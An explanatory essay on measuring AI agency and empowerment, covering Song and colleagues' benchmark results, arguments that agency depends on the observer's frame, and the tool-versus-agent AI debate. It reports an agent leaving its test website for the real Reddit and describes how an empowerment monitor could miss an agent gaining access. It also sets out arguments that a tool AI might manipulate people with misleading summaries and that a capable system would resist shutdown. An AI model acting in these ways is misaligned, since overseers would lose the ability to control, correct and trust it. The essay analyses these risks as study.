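Song and colleagues checked EELMA on three small grids with boxes in them and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three rods. Across the states of these games, EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with values obtained by counting. The researchers treat the counted values as exact, although these come from a limited number of recorded runs. The check shows that EELMA can rank positions by how much influence they give an agent, but not that it ranks different agents correctly, which is how Song and colleagues went on to use it.

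Song and colleagues also had a language model describe each position in many different ways. In the grid, the average estimate stayed close to the value counted from the original descriptions (0.155 bits against 0.134). In the Tower of Hanoi, it fell to 0.025 bits, although the correct value was 0.295. Simple counting came closer, at 0.082 bits. They report a typical error of 0.127 bits for this reworded puzzle, which is hard to reconcile with an average that is 0.27 bits too low. Web pages vary much more than descriptions of four disks, and there are no exact values to compare their estimates with.

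### Why reward should rise with effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) J

J is the agent's reward averaged over many possible goals, e is 2.718, and β is how reliably the agent prefers better options, as in maximum entropy goal-directedness. The argument has three steps:

1. If an agent can get from any state to any other, its present action has no direct effect on where it will be in the very distant future. The two are related only because the same goal lies behind both.
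2. The action therefore can't carry more information about the distant state than it carries about the goal.
3. An agent whose actions depend strongly on its goal earns more reward on average.

The theorem assumes that every state is equally likely to be valuable. An agent that can steer towards many states can then usually steer towards a valuable one. But if only four pages of a thousand-page website are worth reaching, being able to choose among the other 996 earns no reward. The games nearly meet the assumption because Song and colleagues drew the goals at random from the available positions. A correlation between effective empowerment and reward in these games is therefore partly a result of how they chose the goals.

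Even with evenly spread rewards, the guarantee is only a minimum. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved a similar guarantee for an agent that has learned a set of skills and picks the best of them once it knows the reward. They stress that it is "not a ranking result". In their counterexample, which works like the two sound-making machines described earlier, a starting point with two reliable outcomes gives more empowerment but less average reward than one with three less reliable outcomes. They also showed that when rewards favour particular states, mutual information can be arbitrarily large while the benefit of choosing among skills is close to zero.

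Two further details weaken the theorem as a prediction about language models. The minimum depends on β, which may differ between models. In Song and colleagues' version, J also includes a bonus for unpredictable actions, so it doesn't measure performance alone.

The theorem by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues runs in the other direction, from reaching many goals to having influence. It covers both an agent's capacity for influence and the influence its actual behaviour exerts.

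### Agreement in the games and on the websites

Removing the instruction to reason in writing before each move cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Average reward also fell. The capacity stayed the same because the rules and available moves did, so the whole drop came from how the agents played. Letting an agent see its last three responses raised its score in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the Qwen2.5 family, but size made no clear difference in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families.

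When Song and colleagues made the games harder by adding boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below the capacity, and reward fell too. The share of the available influence that an agent uses resembles the goal-directedness score of Everitt and colleagues, but it is not adjusted for the agent's ability.

The web experiments used WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of several kinds of website. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, the newest of which dates from April 2025. They measured performance by discounted reward, which gives more credit for finishing a task in fewer steps. They report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and reward in three of the four domains (the software site GitLab, the forum Reddit, and the administration pages of a shop).

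Unless two models tied, these figures can't be rank correlations of four models, which would have to be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. They match ordinary linear correlations for the three OpenAI models, whose results Song and colleagues list in full: 0.94 for GitLab, 0.86 for Reddit and 0.83 for shop administration. The rank correlations for the same three models are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With three points, chance produces a linear correlation of at least 0.94 in either direction more than a fifth of the time.

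The agreement also depends on giving credit for speed, as the Reddit results show:

| Model | Effective empowerment | Discounted reward | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 bits | 0.015 | 5 of 106 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 bits | 0.054 | 15 of 106 |
| o3 | 0.39 bits | 0.032 | 18 of 105 |

The o3 model completed the most tasks but had the lowest effective empowerment. It completed only three more tasks than GPT-4o, which could be luck. But it completed more than three times as many as GPT-4o-mini, which is unlikely to be chance, and those two models' effective empowerment was the same within the estimator's error. Effective empowerment on this site therefore did not reflect a real difference in capability.

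### Where the measures came apart

In the fourth domain, online shopping, reward hardly changed as effective empowerment rose. GPT-4o had 0.69 bits of effective empowerment and completed 24 of 187 tasks, o3 had 0.55 bits and completed 28, and GPT-4o-mini had 0.50 bits and completed 29. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could navigate the shop but made mistakes when reasoning about prices. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible because a shopper needs more than influence over which page appears. The differences in completion rate are also too small to distinguish the models with only 187 tasks. The result is modest evidence that effective empowerment can vary among agents of similar skill.

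Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly on the Reddit tasks, although its effective empowerment was about the same as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 runs, it left the test's copy of Reddit for outside pages, most often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues first write that this "artificially inflates" the empowerment estimate, but later describe it as genuine control over things irrelevant to the task.

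The second description is better because an agent that types a web address does determine which page it sees next, so the estimator was right to count these actions as influential. Influence is separate from success here because the measure doesn't depend on what the influence is for. A researcher could exclude outside pages from the calculation. Ji, Lin and colleagues restrict their own measure in a similar way, because an agent may otherwise score highly by changing "controllable but meaningless variables". In Crafter, a survival game, they counted only the items the agent was carrying. But choosing what to count makes the measure depend on goals again, as it would in the T-maze.

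The customer-service tests came from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to change a company's records. The agent passes if the final records match the correct ones. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

In the retail tasks, the smaller models had higher effective empowerment. They invented many kinds of invalid tool call, each of which produced a different error message, so their actions predicted what they would observe next. In the same way, a record of past actions gave an agent in a locked cell 4.64 bits of empowerment. The invalid calls did not change the shop's records, so they would have no influence if empowerment were measured on the records instead of the messages. The models also passed only 3% to 7% of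 the 115 tasks, so the test showed hardly any difference in capability between them. The reversed order therefore results from measuring empowerment on error messages and from using a test that was too hard, and it is poor evidence that less capable models have more agency.

Song and colleagues contrast this with the airline tasks, where effective empowerment rose with model size (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74) and ranked the models in the same order as reward. But Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a program that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, because some customers ask for things the rules forbid and the correct outcome is to change nothing. The models passed 28% to 34%, which Song and colleagues treat as safely above the floor. The same program passes 6% of the retail tasks, so the models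 were at or near the floor in both domains.

An agent that does nothing has an effective empowerment of zero, but it beats all three models on the airline tasks because of a fault in the scoring. Stronger models have also done badly on these tasks. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used a different set-up, GPT-5 passed 30% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%. The agreement on the airline tasks is therefore no more informative than the reversal on the retail tasks. The gap between pass rates of 28% and 34% is only three of the 50 tasks, and three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

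Song and colleagues also pooled the results within each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Points compared | Rank correlation with reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 16 (four models in four domains) | 0.39 |
| τ-bench | 6 (three models in two domains) | 0.71 |

The overall correlation for WebArena is much weaker than the correlations within three of its domains. The τ-bench correlation is higher, but the models' ranking by effective empowerment agreed with their ranking by reward in one domain and conflicted with it in the other, so the positive correlation must come mainly from differences between the domains. Both reward and effective empowerment tended to be higher for airline tasks than for retail ones, which is little evidence of whether more capable models have more influence.

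Effective empowerment predicted reward better than five simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was. The best of these had a correlation with reward of 0.16 on WebArena. On τ-bench the best was the share of visited states that were new, with a correlation of 0.60. Effective empowerment's advantage on τ-bench is small, given that there are only six data points.

The estimated score also rose when an agent gained access rights. Song and colleagues propose monitoring agents for such rises to catch gains in influence that nobody listed in advance. Cases where the score and reward differed matter less for this purpose, because a monitor should detect influence whether or not it helps with the assigned task. Varied error messages could still cause false alarms, and a monitor could miss an agent that always gains access in the same way, because an action that never varies carries no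 information.

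## Whether agency depends on the observer's frame

The ranking of models in Song and colleagues' retail tests depended on counting error messages as outcomes. All the measures described so far require similar choices, such as where the system ends or which goals it might have. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) call a set of such choices a reference frame and argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without adopting one. If so, a gap between agency and capability might come from the researcher's frame rather than the systems.

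### One thermostat in several frames

Suppose a thermostat decides once an hour whether to heat a room. The room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A working thermostat heats only when the room is cold, while a broken one always heats. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, gives them these scores per choice:

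| | Goal: keep the room near 20°C | Goal: burn as much gas as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Thermostat stuck on "heat" | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An observer who considers only the first goal will find that the working thermostat is goal-directed and the stuck one isn't. An observer who considers only the second goal will find the opposite, and one who allows both goals will rate both devices as fully goal-directed.

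The score also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose the switch works but the sensor is wrong 20% of the time about whether the room is too cold or too warm. If the system is the switch alone, it scores 1 bit, like the mouse that always followed its unreliable nose. If the system includes the sensor, it observes the room's real temperature and makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, so it scores 0.278 bits. The thermostat heats the room correctly in 80% of hours either way.

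### Where the conditions come from

Abel and colleagues take their conditions for agency mainly from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, and also draw on Moreno (2018), in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*. Barandiaran and his co-authors require an agent to define its own individuality, to be the active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and to regulate that interaction by norms of its own. They apply the conditions to five cases:

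| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent. The tremors come from the person's own body but serve no goal, and the kitten gets the warmth it needs from its mother's effort.

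The second condition was hard to make precise. An agent needn't supply the energy for its movement, since a gliding bird uses the wind's. Statistical measures of influence also have trouble distinguishing someone who dives off a cliff from someone who slips, because both fall in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on the idea that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other, as the diver does by jumping.

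They also argue that an observer can't supply the agent's boundary. If being an agent required an observer to draw the boundary, that observer would need another observer to draw theirs, and so on without end. They instead look for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. A cell's membrane and chemical reactions form such a network, but a thermostat's sensor and switch don't, because neither would decay without the other.

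The regress is a problem for a theory of what makes something an agent, but not for measurement, because an observer can measure a system without first proving that observers are individuals. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) also separates how a system draws its own boundary from how it starts an action. It addresses only the second question and takes the boundary as given.

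### The argument for frames, condition by condition

Abel and colleagues split the norm condition in two, making four conditions: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting behaviour to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that facts about the system don't determine.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary condition with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which an observer could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They concede that this condition may differ in kind from the others, because choosing a boundary means choosing which system to ask about. The switch and the whole thermostat are different systems, so their different scores aren't surprising, just as an engine weighs less than the car around it. Abel and colleagues also require an agent only to have a boundary,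 whereas their source requires it to produce one. Someone who holds to the source's condition can reply that the observer doesn't choose a cell's boundary.

That reply still leaves the observer to choose which kind of process to study. The interdependent processes might be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, and Barandiaran and colleagues expect several such networks to overlap in one body. After choosing, the observer can discover where the network ends.

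To judge whether a system is the source of its actions, Abel and colleagues use a test proposed by Kenton and colleagues, which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues say that the test's results depend on which variables the researcher includes. In their example of a mouse on ice, the mouse's decision affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. The test labels the position as the mouse's goal if the researcher leaves the cheese out of the model, and as its decision if the researcher leaves out the actual decision.

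These omissions change the labels, but the test still finds an agent. Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that one reasonable set of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. The thermostat is close to an example, since it fails the test alone and passes together with its designers, but adding the designers again changes the system being tested. Kenton and colleagues say only that the level of detail may affect whether the test finds an agent. They also give rules for choosing variables. For instance, a researcher should be able to measure and alter each variable, and setting one should never rule out a value of another. These rules keep the choice of model from being arbitrary, though several models may satisfy them.

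The argument about goals is the most persuasive of the four. Any behaviour fits some goal, and a reward function that is zero everywhere fits all behaviour because it makes every action equally good. Abel and colleagues conclude that an observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. The table of thermostats supports the need for a further principle, but calling the choice arbitrary is too strong, because some principles suit a given purpose better than others. For example, an engineer deciding which thermostat to replace has good reason to ignore the goal of burning gas.

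For adaptation, they observe that a fixed policy adapts in the sense that its output changes with its input, but not in the sense that its rule changes. This difference comes more from the two meanings of "adapt" than from the observer's frame. A researcher can measure both properties, and every observer who uses the same definition should get the same answer.

Their conclusion that agency depends on the frame also does not follow just because each of the four conditions depends on it. A system that fails the same condition in every acceptable frame is not an agent in any of them. If Barandiaran and colleagues are right about boundaries, the thermostat is such a system.

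### Objections to measuring goals at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard concentrate on the third condition. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they give separate arguments against tests of behaviour and tests of a system's internal workings.

Some of their objections to behavioural tests use cases where success and failure look the same. If a maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route reaches the black hole equally well. They think the verdict in the second case may depend on how a researcher models it. But MEG is zero in both cases as long as every route has the same utility, and zero is a sensible score for behaviour that gives no evidence about a goal.

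Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, food in general, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. The thermostat's goal is ambiguous in the same way, because "keep the room at 20°C" and "keep the sensor at 20°C" normally predict the same behaviour. If someone holds a match to the sensor, the heating goes off while the room gets colder, so only the second goal still fits. Experiments like this rule out some possible goals, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

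Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that watch each other while looking for cheese. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. Calculating optimal behaviour requires assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The need for assumptions supports their conclusion, but the amount of computation doesn't, because a quantity can be very hard to calculate and still have a definite value.

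Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal tests on the grounds that different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, so a probe trained on one system may fail on another. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that networks don't encode goals directly, although they acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job. The result is weak evidence that the networks contained no information about their tasks. Testing each network on both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned, and the probes that recovered a rough map from GPT-OSS-20B used the model's activity, not its weights.

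They add that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse may reliably find cheese while representing only "something yellow", so a perfect reading of its brain would reveal no representation of cheese. The thermostat's parts likewise register the sensor's temperature and contain nothing about a room.

Rajcic and Søgaard say that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, and they accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to observe AI systems in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence. But the observer of a simulation also has to decide what counts as persisting and what the system is persisting at.

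### Relative but still measurable

A quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. A seated train passenger has a speed of zero relative to the seat and 100 km/h relative to the track, and everyone who measures against the track gets the same answer. Similarly, observers who agree beforehand on the boundary and the candidate goals will calculate the same MEG for the thermostat.

The comparison with speed has limits. Someone who knows how fast the train is moving can convert either speed into the other, and someone who knows the sensor's error rate can similarly convert the thermostat's score from 1 bit at one boundary to 0.278 at the other. But a score for one goal generally doesn't determine the score for another without a full record of the system's behaviour. Changing the frame can also reverse a ranking. The working thermostat is more goal-directed than the stuck one for one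 goal and less so for the other, whereas a train that is 20 km/h faster than another on the same track is still 20 km/h faster when both are measured from a moving car. Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined frames mathematically, so there is no general rule for converting scores between them.

### Looking for an answer inside the system

Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence in a footnote because it would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. That is a reason to want an objective criterion, but it doesn't show that one exists. They propose as a necessary condition that a system change its own rules as a result of its own activity, which only Class III systems do.

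Kagan and colleagues illustrate this with simulated memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to them. An ideal memristor retains the effects of past inputs but follows a fixed law, which puts it in Class II. Adding slowly changing variables that adjust the strength and offset of its input in response to its recent activity puts it in Class III. When they applied a regular wave to both devices, a graph of the ideal memristor's current against its voltage kept retracing the same loop, while the adaptive device's loop gradually shifted.

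The shift is measurable, but the classification still involves a choice. The slow variables follow fixed equations. An observer can count them as part of the device's memory, which makes it a Class II device with more memory, or as part of its rule, which makes it a Class III device. Kagan and colleagues separate memory from rule by speed, which is reasonable but a matter of degree. They also place thermostats in Class I, even those that adjust their thresholds, but a thermostat that did so in response to its own earlier outputs would fit their formula for Class III.

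Ohmura and colleagues object that predicting a system's behaviour isn't the same as finding what causes it. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions. They propose that the highest level requires a system's overall states, such as beliefs and desires, to follow laws that aren't determined by the laws governing its parts. Changes in those states then act on the parts through feedback.

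On their account, an agent can't set itself a target such as 20°C, because the scale of degrees comes from social agreement. This is a doubtful reason to exclude thermostats, since a thermostat's metal strip bends enough to close the switch at the same temperature whatever people call it. The proposal also requires a researcher to specify which overall states count, so the choice of frame may move from the observer's list of goals to the description of the system.

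### Whether capability is relative too

Capability scores also depend on a frame. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare it with a circuit of a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb although none of its parts can alone. Similarly, a thermostat that keeps a small room at 20°C may fail in a large hall with the same heater.

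Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is specific to tasks and that no single scale can compare all agents. The second claim may go too far, since two agents can often attempt the same task in the same context. But the first claim is enough to show that needing a frame isn't a problem unique to agency measures. Even Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence depends on the choice of a reference computer.

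In the thermostat example, the choice of goal affects both the agency score and the performance score. The working thermostat makes the right choice 100% of the time if the task is to keep the room comfortable, and 50% of the time if the task is to burn gas. For the stuck thermostat, these percentages are reversed. Agency and performance therefore agree for each goal. But a researcher who measured agency by gas burned and performance by comfort would find a perfect double dissociation, caused entirely by using a different goal for each measure.

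The choice of boundary between agent and environment can change an agency score without changing performance. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) examined this for programs that learn from rewards. In one example, a program has only one possible action, which earns 1 in half of all situations and 0 in the rest. The program can't tell the situations apart, so it always predicts 0.5. If whatever hides the difference counts as part of the environment, there is only one situation and the prediction is correct. If it counts as part of the program, there are two situations and the prediction is wrong in both. A standard formula guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 in the first case and only −0.5 in the second, but the program earns an average of 0.5 in both.

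The best achievable performance can also depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn. No switch could score above 80% with the faulty sensor's readings, while a whole thermostat could reach 100% with a better sensor. A raw score of 80% is the same in either frame, but as a share of the best possible score it is 100% for the switch and 80% for the whole thermostat.

A boundary can therefore create or remove a difference in agency between systems that perform equally well. Suppose a second thermostat has a perfect sensor, but its switch does the wrong thing 20% of the time:

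| | MEG of the switch alone | MEG of the whole thermostat | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | 1 bit | 0.278 bits | 80% |
| Faulty switch | 0.278 bits | 0.278 bits | 80% |

If we draw the boundary around the switch, the two devices perform equally but differ in goal-directedness. The difference disappears if we draw it around the whole thermostat. Anyone could still open the devices and find where each one goes wrong, but the score reflects this only under the narrower boundary.

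Researchers who compare AI systems also have to choose what to include in the system, because a language model usually works with written instructions, tools and a program that passes messages between them. Two models might perform equally well even though one misreads its tools' output and the other reads it correctly but chooses badly. Whether their measured agency differs could then depend on whether reading the output counts as part of the system.

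## The argument that capable tools become agents

The distinction between tool AI and agent AI also depends on the boundary between working out what to do and doing it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the distinction while criticising the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His main example, in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow, change or ignore it. Karnofsky sees no reason to expect Google Maps to trick anyone, because no part of the program works to increase a utility. He accepts that someone could fit a utility function to what it does, as they could to any behaviour.

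On his definition, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains the calculation to a person, including the action's likely effects and which other actions scored well.

Karnofsky predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can, would be a tool by default. He argued that almost all software could already run this way. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, for example, but it could just as easily have listed its best answers with their scores. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them. Both steps come before any action, so programmers who could separate them from the rest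 could leave out the instructions to act.

Karnofsky answered three objections. The first was that an AI would have to rewrite itself to become very capable, and that this would make it an agent. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and leave a new tool. The second was that gathering data is a way of acting, but he thought a tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. The third was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He didn't deny this, but thought it called for security measures against reckless developers.

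### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, conceded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a tool might be the best design. But he objected that "just make suggestions" sounds simple in English but would not be simple to build. A general version of Google Maps would have to understand what its user wants, predict the effects of actions, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain the results. An agent needs the first three abilities too, so making a tool safe would take much of the same expertise as making an agent safe.

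Even calculating an answer to report can take a lot of work. Researchers needed about 30 years to prove that some Rubik's Cube positions take at least 20 moves to solve, and then to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. An AI that improved on human solutions to such problems would have to do original research and write its own code before it had an answer to report.

Explaining a tool's recommendations is also difficult. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The user must either trust that answer without checking it or ask for a simpler one, and the program then needs a rule for choosing among simpler answers. If the rule were to choose whichever answer made the user happiest, the program might do best by persuading the user to take drugs.

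Yudkowsky also disputed that software usually makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs buy shares without asking anyone. People overlook these cases because they mostly notice software that displays things to them.

His point about explanations is the most damaging to Karnofsky's proposal. A program that picks whichever answer will have the best effects acts through its reader. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) could give such a program a high score for what its readers do, even though it only produces text. Karnofsky's definition of a tool excludes this program because a tool's second step, after scoring, is only to report. But the proposal applies only where programmers can separate scoring from reporting, and nobody writes these as separate pieces of code in a language model.

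### Whether agents compete and learn better

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two arguments that tools will lose out to agents. One is economic:

1. People mostly want results, and advice is a substitute. (Empirical)
2. A person who approves each action causes a delay, and the faster the AI becomes, the larger that delay's share of the total time. (True by arithmetic if the person's speed stays the same)
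3. Where speed or cost decides who wins, those who remove the person will win. (Empirical)

Suppose a program takes ten minutes to choose an action and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Removing the person halves the total time. If a better program needs only one minute, removing the person cuts the total from eleven minutes to one, so the temptation to remove the person grows as the program improves.

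Gwern's evidence includes a form of chess in which people and programs play as teams. At first the human players chose most of the moves, and later they picked among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, the results increasingly depended on the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents in other fields. The economic argument is a forecast of what people will choose to build, so it could be right even if a tool could be just as intelligent as an agent.

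Gwern's other argument denies that it could:

1. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can limit itself to answering questions. (True by definition)
2. An agent can learn when acting helps and when it doesn't. (Empirical)
3. Some actions, such as choosing which data to collect, make learning faster or better. (Empirical)

So the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool, and probably more so. Gwern calls the core of this argument a "trivial proof", but adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

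A program that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a pipe has 1,000 joints and a leak somewhere between two neighbouring ones, and a test at any joint shows which side of it the leak is on. A program that chooses each test can start in the middle and keep halving the range, so it needs at most ten tests. A program that receives results from joints picked at random must get results from both joints next to the leak, which takes about 1,500 tests on average.

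But the program could name the next joint to test and let a plumber do the work, as Karnofsky suggested, and it would still need only ten tests. This tool would lose time waiting for the plumber, which is the economic argument again, but it would still have the advantage of choosing which joints to test.

Many of Gwern's other examples are choices made inside a computer. A neural network can choose which parts of an image to process in detail or how long to work on a question, and a program can choose the settings for its own training. These choices improve performance, but a program that makes them and then displays a route is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Gwern would object that no sharp line separates a program from its surroundings. For instance, when many drivers follow the same app, their driving changes the traffic it predicts. The app does influence its surroundings, but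 so does a weather forecast that keeps people away from a beach, and few people would call the forecast an agent.

### Plans that use the AI itself

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool's own advice could bring about the change:

1. A tool AI looks for the plan that best achieves a goal with its users' resources. (True by definition)
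2. The AI is one of those resources. (Empirical, but true of almost any program that its users could allow to act)
3. For most goals, the best plan puts the AI to work as an agent. (Empirical)
4. People will carry out the plan. (Empirical)

None of this has to be explicit in the plan. The plan could copy the software into an agent as a side effect, or require people to consult the AI so often that they were in effect working for it.

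The third premise is doubtful for narrow tools. Google Maps only compares routes along roads, so giving Google Maps control of the car is never one of its options. The premise is more plausible for an AI that can consider any kind of plan, and increasingly so as the AI becomes more capable.

Armstrong had already raised a related worry in *Tools versus agents* (2012). The best plan for a complicated goal would be a long list of technical steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or running a certain program. People couldn't judge the plan without a summary, so their safety would depend on how the AI chose what to include. If the rule was that people should later agree the summary was good, a plan that altered their minds would satisfy the rule.

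Whether a misleading summary can raise a plan's score depends on what the tool scores. Suppose plan A would be worth 100 if people carried it out, but only 10% would accept it. Plan B would be worth 60, and 90% would accept it. A tool that scores each plan as if people will follow it ranks A first. A tool that scores the expected result of displaying each plan ranks B first, by 54 to 10. But if a misleading summary would make 90% of people accept A, displaying A with that summary scores 90, so the second tool ranks it above B.

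Karnofsky described the first program and Armstrong worried about the second. Readers of the 2012 essay drew a similar distinction between a program that reports which plans would give a high value of P and one that chooses its report to raise P. A designer who writes the scoring rule by hand can choose the first kind, but a developer who trains a model by rewarding answers that people like may unintentionally get something closer to the second.

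### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a more general argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023):

1. A system "wants" an outcome, in a behavioural sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. (A definition)
2. Long tasks in the real world involve many unforeseen obstacles. (Empirical)
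3. A system that reliably completes such tasks therefore wants their outcomes in this sense. (Follows from the definition)
4. The outcomes that a trained system wants will probably differ from the ones its developers intended. (Empirical)
5. Such a system will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. (Empirical)

In this sense, a chess program "wants" checkmate if it wins no matter how its opponent plays, regardless of how it works internally. Soares calls the connection between wanting and long tasks "almost tautological". For example, if a task has 100 steps with a 5% chance of an obstacle at each, a system that fails at the first obstacle completes the task 0.6% of the time. A system that gets past 90% of obstacles and then resumes the task completes it about 61% of the time.

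MEG makes the third premise true in much the same way, because its score for a known goal on a fixed task rises with performance above chance. The premise isn't true by definition under Everitt and colleagues' score, which corrects for ability, or under empowerment, which doesn't depend on the system's policy.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) used short, simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability to predict how well AI agents would do on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. One test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. This fits Soares's view, but models that are better at one thing are usually better at most others, so high correlations would be likely even if adaptability had no special role. The tests also measure a skill, whether a model can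 adjust when given a task, and don't show whether it pursues anything when it has no task.

The danger comes from the fourth and fifth premises, and neither is true by definition. Soares says he offers even less argument for the fourth than for the connection with long tasks. His example is human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced creatures that want good meals and warm nights and later invented birth control. Turner and co-authors' theorems about POWER give the fifth some support, since a shut-down system can reach few goals. But those theorems concern optimal policies, and one of a system's goals could be to stay within its instructions.

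### The case for keeping them apart

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, has replied to Gwern that tool AIs and agent AIs are specialists more than competitors. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't argue that a person must approve every action. But he argues that training a model to predict a fixed collection of data is the most efficient known way to turn computation into intelligence. He says that training GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to predict used 99.9% of its training computation, and that a light addition then turned it into a useful chatbot. If he is right, most of a model's capability is there before anyone adds agency, and developers can decide how much agency to add.

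A small share of the computation could still account for much of the ability to complete long tasks. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation. This suggests that reinforcement learning was still a minor expense in early 2026, as Barak's view implies, but that its expansion was driving much of the progress on long tasks.

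Prediction alone can also produce agent-like behaviour. Gwern notes that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could convincingly play an agent because its training text contains so many descriptions of people pursuing goals.

A second reply is that a model can be part of a system that wants an outcome, in Soares's sense, without wanting it on its own. Suppose a person with a difficult project asks a language model for advice after every setback and follows it. Together they keep pursuing the same goal, so the pair wants the outcome. The model alone doesn't, because it would do nothing further if the person stopped asking. A short program could replace the person by carrying out the model's advice and feeding each result back to it. The program and the model would together be an agent, although the model hadn't changed. This supports Karnofsky's claim that the steps are separable. It also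 means anyone with access to a capable tool can make an agent from it with little work.

Some difficult tasks may require less persistence against real-world obstacles than Soares assumes. Running a company for ten years means dealing with surprises. Designing a rocket engine is also long and difficult, but most of the obstacles are part of the design problem itself, and a system could deliver finished drawings without having to overcome opposition from people or respond to unexpected events.

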